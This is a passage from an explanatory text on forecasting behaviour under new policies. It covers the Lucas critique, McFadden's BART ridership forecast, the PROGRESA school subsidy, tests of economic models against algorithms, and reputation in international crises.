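Governments often want to know how people will respond to an untried policy. In the early 1970s, economists usually answered with large statistical models, which used past data to estimate how spending, investment and prices moved together. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these models could not answer such questions because the patterns in the data came from decisions people had made under the old policy. People who understood a new policy would decide differently, and the patterns would change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Row made the same mistake in the game with a charge on Left when he kept counting Column's old moves after her payoffs had changed.

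### A temporary tax credit

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of a new machine. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had used past data to estimate how much more American firms would invest under such a credit. Their method assumed that firms would expect any credit to be permanent. But a government using the credit to fight a recession makes it temporary so that firms will buy machines sooner.

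Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and a firm's cost of capital is 14 per cent. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs the firm $29, of which $15 is lost value and $14 is the cost of capital. A permanent credit of 10 per cent makes every machine, new or used, 10 per cent cheaper, so a year's use costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time, and in any year without it there is a one in five chance that it will start the next year. A firm that buys while the credit is on spends $102.60, including the cost of capital, and ends the year with a machine worth the full $85, because new machines no longer qualify for the credit. The year's use costs $17.60. A firm that buys while the credit is off risks its machine losing value when the credit returns, so it expects a year's use to cost $30.70. The credit therefore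 saves the firm $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to this saving, so a forecaster using Hall and Jorgenson's method would expect less than a quarter of the true effect.

Lucas thought the real ratio would be somewhat smaller, because firms take longer to adjust than his model assumed. He also calculated the ratio without comparing forecasts with events. To make this calculation, a forecaster has to know how long firms expect the credit to last. The United States introduced its credit in 1962, and Lucas thought it might be impossible to work out how firms had interpreted such a new policy.

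Lucas accepted that the statistical models forecast the near future well. Forecasters kept correcting them. If a model had recently predicted too much investment, for example, they lowered its next forecast by the average error. This works while behaviour changes slowly, but fails when a policy makes people change it suddenly, as Lucas expected an openly temporary income tax surcharge to do.

The critique also applies to forecasts from purposes if people's estimated tastes shift with the policy. Lucas expected people's willingness to work more in one year and less in the next to be fairly stable, but he did not show that it was. An economist estimates tastes from behaviour under one policy, and the estimates can be distorted by whatever the economist's model leaves out. For example, if people save partly from habits they formed under the old pension rules, an economist whose model omits habits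 will mistake the habitual saving for patience, and the estimated patience may change when the rules do.

Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended was itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman discusses this difficulty in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* and proposes that economists also model how governments choose their policies. These arguments show that either kind of forecast can fail after a change, but we can learn which fails more only by comparing forecasts with what happened.

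### A railway that had not opened

McFadden's forecast for BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, is a well-known test of this kind. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, before they could take BART to work, and used the logit rule to estimate how much they cared about factors such as cost and waiting time. The team then forecast their choices by adding BART to the options and assuming that their tastes would stay the same. In 1975, after BART had become an option, the team interviewed the same people again. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) gives the results for journeys to work.

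| | Actual share | Predicted share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast, made in 1973, predicted that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. Planners had based it loosely on the gravity model of traffic between zones, and McFadden thought they had added some boosterism. BART's own first forecast of total ridership was also far too high. According to ACCESS Magazine, it predicted 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual number was 131,400.

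The official forecast was easy to beat. It was wrong by nearly 9 percentage points, while a prediction that nobody would take BART to work would have been wrong by 6.2.

McFadden also admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so they gave too little weight to reaching BART by car or bus. They also expected too many people to keep using buses. These errors cancelled out by chance in the BART forecast, but not in the rest of the table, where the forecast for buses is 2.7 points too high and the forecast for driving alone is 4.1 points too low. The average error across the four ways of travelling, about 2 points, is a fairer measure of how well the method worked than the 0.1-point error for BART.

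Most later rail forecasts for other American cities were much less accurate, according to the writer in ACCESS Magazine, although planners could have used McFadden's published models. The writer blamed the methods and motives behind over-optimistic projections. The BART result therefore shows that a forecast from purposes can be accurate for an option nobody has used, but not how often such forecasts will be accurate.

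### A subsidy that nobody had received

Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families to send their children to school. The government introduced it as a randomised experiment, so researchers could measure its effects by comparing families who were offered the money with similar families who were not. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used this experiment to test a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model without data from after the programme began, then compared the effects it predicted with the measured ones. An earlier version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, explains that they used the control families and the treatment families before the experiment, so no family in the data had received a subsidy.

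The prediction was possible because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and children's wages differ from place to place. Suppose 60 per cent of children attend school in a village where a child can earn 100 pesos a week, and 70 per cent attend in a similar village where a child can earn 75. If the government offers families in the first village 25 pesos a week for attendance, sending a child to school will cost them 75 pesos, the same as in the second. A forecaster can therefore expect attendance to rise to about 70 per cent. He should adjust this figure for income, because a family in the first village will be 25 pesos better off than one in the second, whether the child works or goes to school.

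Todd and Wolpin found that their model's predictions tracked the measured effects of the subsidy. The subsidy was new, but the model assumed that parents' preferences stayed the same. The simplest rival forecast was that families offered the subsidy would behave like families without it. The error in that forecast equals the whole effect of the programme, which the experiment measured.

Their method assumes that parents treat a peso from the grant like a peso of a child's wages. Parents may not, because money can be worth more to a family when it has school shoes and books to buy. Other economists have relaxed this assumption, but they used data from families who had been offered the grant, which a forecaster doesn't have before a programme begins.

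### Economic models against flexible algorithms

The rival forecasts for BART and the subsidy were crude. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, set up a harder contest by giving both sides the same data. Each side had to predict a lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sum of money a person would consider just as good as the lottery. The data covered 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers.

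The comparison was between two models from economics and two flexible algorithms that assume nothing about what people want. Of the economic models, expected utility has one adjustable number, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows for people treating losses differently from gains and giving too much or too little weight to a probability. One of the algorithms, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into classes using yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities, then makes the same prediction for every lottery in a class.

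Andrews and colleagues first tested each method on people from the same group that had supplied its data. The algorithms did better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 per cent larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21 per cent larger.

They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided each method's error in the new group by the smallest error that any method achieved when fitted to that group itself, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90 per cent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes did just as well in a new group, but its worst failures were much larger.

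Both the people and the lotteries differed from group to group. To find out which change mattered, the researchers used a study of 30 countries in which almost every group had faced the same 27 lotteries. In that study, the raw errors of the economic models and the algorithms were indistinguishable. So knowing that people want money can help a forecaster a lot when the lotteries change, but it gives little advantage when only the people change, because tastes for risk differ between countries and both the models and the algorithms get them wrong.

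The paper gives an example in which someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. From this valuation alone, a forecaster has to predict how much the same person would value a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of one in ten and $10 otherwise. The true answer in the example is $11. A decision tree fitted to the first valuation predicts $3, although the lottery always pays at least $10. Expected utility, fitted to the same valuation, predicts a little under $11.

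In three of the groups, every lottery offered the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the researchers trained the methods on one of these groups, the random forest's error in a new group was about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when they trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also reduced the algorithms' disadvantage, presumably because they were trained on a wider range of lotteries.

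A forecast can succeed in a new setting without referring to wants. Jha and colleagues' programs also kept some of their accuracy in a new grid, because they described an agent's movements in terms of walls and blocks instead of listing its steps. The economic models, unlike the random forest, had a rule for relating new lotteries to the ones they were fitted to.

### From one game to another

The forecasts so far concerned groups. A forecaster would also like to measure what an individual wants in one situation and use it to predict what that person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this with 61 people who each played four different games, with no feedback until the end.

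They used a theory of inequality aversion by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having either less or more than others. If a player gets *x* pounds and her partner gets a smaller amount *y*, her utility is

*x* − β(*x* − *y*),

where β measures how much she minds being ahead. To find β, the researchers asked each person to choose between taking £20 while a partner got nothing and an equal payment to both. Someone who is indifferent between the £20 and a payment of £12 each has a β of 0.4, because 20 − 20β is then 12.

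This number can be used to predict choices in two of the other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide £20, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Starting from an equal split, each extra pound the proposer keeps puts her £2 further ahead and changes her utility by 1 − 2β, so she should offer half if β is above 0.5. In the public-good game, both players start with £10, and every pound that either one contributes pays 70p to each of them. Contributing a pound costs a player 30p and reduces any lead she has by £1, so she should give nothing if β is below 0.3.

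| Prediction | People it applies to | People in the whole group who did this | People it applies to who did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| β above 0.5: offer half | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| β below 0.3: contribute nothing | 20 | 17 | 7 |

About as many people made each choice as the theory predicts, but they were often not the people it predicts would make it. Eleven of the 26 people with a β below 0.5 offered half, and ten of the 41 with a β above 0.3 contributed nothing. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate among the people for whom the theory predicts that choice.

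In the public-good game, a forecaster would have done better by ignoring β. About 90 per cent of players in an earlier experiment with a similar game had contributed something. A forecaster who therefore predicted that everyone would contribute would have been right for 44 of the 61 players. One who predicted that people would contribute only if their β was above 0.3 would have been right for 38. This second rule is simpler than the theory, which allows people with a high β to give nothing if they expect their partner to give little.

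These expectations are one reason the forecasts for individuals may have failed, since even a selfish proposer may offer half if she fears rejection. Another possible reason is that each person played each game only once, and single acts are a noisy measure of anything stable, as Newcomb found with the boys at his summer camp. Blanco and colleagues concluded that the theory captures different motives in different games, and that a person can have one of these motives strongly without having the others. Earlier studies had found people fairly consistent across variants of the same game. So a preference measured in one kind of situation may carry over to a new price or prize, but not to a different kind of interaction.

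They also mention one test with the opposite result, in which β helped to predict individuals but the theory got the overall proportions wrong. Predicting a group well therefore doesn't guarantee predicting its members well, or the other way round.

### Backing down in a crisis

Governments have to make such forecasts about individual states, such as whether one that backed down in one dispute will back down in the next. In 2005 the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests. In his study of crises in the 1930s and the Cold War, he found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers based their predictions on whether an opponent had backed down before.

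*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) used statistics on disputes between states and reached a different conclusion. It compared countries that had recently backed down with countries that had not, and found that past conduct was closely connected with the chance of a new challenge. The connection held for states that had only watched the earlier dispute and after changes of leader, though there were signs that it was weaker across different kinds of issue. Their War on the Rocks article, *What American Credibility Myth*, adds that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are also more likely to face further challenges.

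They think Press overlooked the effect for two reasons. First, if a state backs down, its rivals may conclude that it cares little about what was at stake, so the retreat can shape how they later discuss its interests even if nobody mentions it. Second, Press looked at decisions during crises, when leaders concentrate on new information such as troop movements. A state's record should matter most before a crisis, when a rival is deciding whether to start one.

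Inverse planning shows how this could work. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to care a lot or a little about its overseas territories. A state that cares a lot backs down with probability 0.2, and one that cares little with probability 0.8. If the state backs down, the rival should lower the chance that it cares a lot to 20 per cent, and may decide to challenge it. In the crisis that follows, the state sends a fleet, which it would do with probability 0.9 if it cares a lot and 0.1 if it cares little. The chance that it cares a lot is now 69 per cent. Without the earlier retreat it would have been 90 per cent, so the record still affects the rival's forecast, even though a historian who reads the minutes will find its leaders talking about the fleet.

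Press and his critics can therefore both be right about what leaders say in a crisis. But their claims conflict if Press means that past retreats have no influence at all, because states that had recently backed down should then face no more challenges than others. Press accepted that it would count as evidence for reputation if leaders used an opponent's history to judge its interests. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a critic of the simple theory of reputation also grants that a state's record probably has some influence, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

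Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistics have another possible explanation. A state may back down because it is weak or indifferent, and challengers may notice this without needing to see the retreat. The results held when the researchers used different measures and statistical models, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their paper also cites a study by Vesna Danilovic, who found that a state's interests in a dispute are a better predictor than its reputation of whether it can deter an attack on an ally.

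These findings are about how governments forecast, and a forecast can influence a government without being right. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain would not respond with force, because he thought it had chosen to negotiate rather than fight ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. Britain sent a task force and retook the islands. The Argentine leaders had inferred a purpose from past behaviour, but no foreign army had seized British territory at Suez or in Rhodesia. This is like expecting someone's β to predict what she will do in a different game.

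### When each kind of forecast wins

A forecast from past behaviour is wrong to the extent that the change alters what people do, whereas a forecast from purposes is wrong to the extent that the forecaster misjudges what people want, what they believe or how they choose. Forecasts from past behaviour are therefore more accurate when the change matters little to the people concerned, even if it looks important to an outsider. They are also more accurate when nothing relevant has changed, as in Andrews and colleagues' tests within one group, because a flexible method can pick up regularities that a theory of wants leaves out.

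Forecasts based on purposes do better than those based on past behaviour when people face a new option, price or rule that a forecaster can describe in terms they already care about. For example, a forecaster can describe a new railway by its fare and travel time, and a school subsidy by how much of a child's lost wage it offsets. People also have to know about the change and understand it roughly as the forecaster does. If firms think a permanent tax credit is temporary, a forecaster who knows they want profit may still predict too little investment.

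The advantage of forecasting from purposes usually shrinks with time. Before BART opened, planners had no past ridership to forecast from. Once it had run for a year, they could forecast the next year's ridership from the last without knowing why people travelled, though they would need to consider purposes again if the fare doubled.

Predicting that a person in an unfamiliar kind of situation will do what most people do there can be more accurate than predicting from that person's purposes or past behaviour. In the public-good game, Blanco and colleagues could predict players' choices better from the behaviour of an earlier group of strangers than from the players' own answers in another game. But this method gives the same forecast for everyone, so a government that must decide which of several rivals is likely to fight needs more information.

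Past behaviour also supplied most of what the successful forecasters knew about purposes. McFadden learnt from earlier journeys how much travellers minded a long wait, and Todd and Wolpin learnt from unsubsidised families how parents weighed schooling against a child's wage. A forecaster with records from before and after an earlier change can test both methods in the same way, by setting aside the records from after the change, making each forecast from the rest, and seeing which comes closer to what happened.
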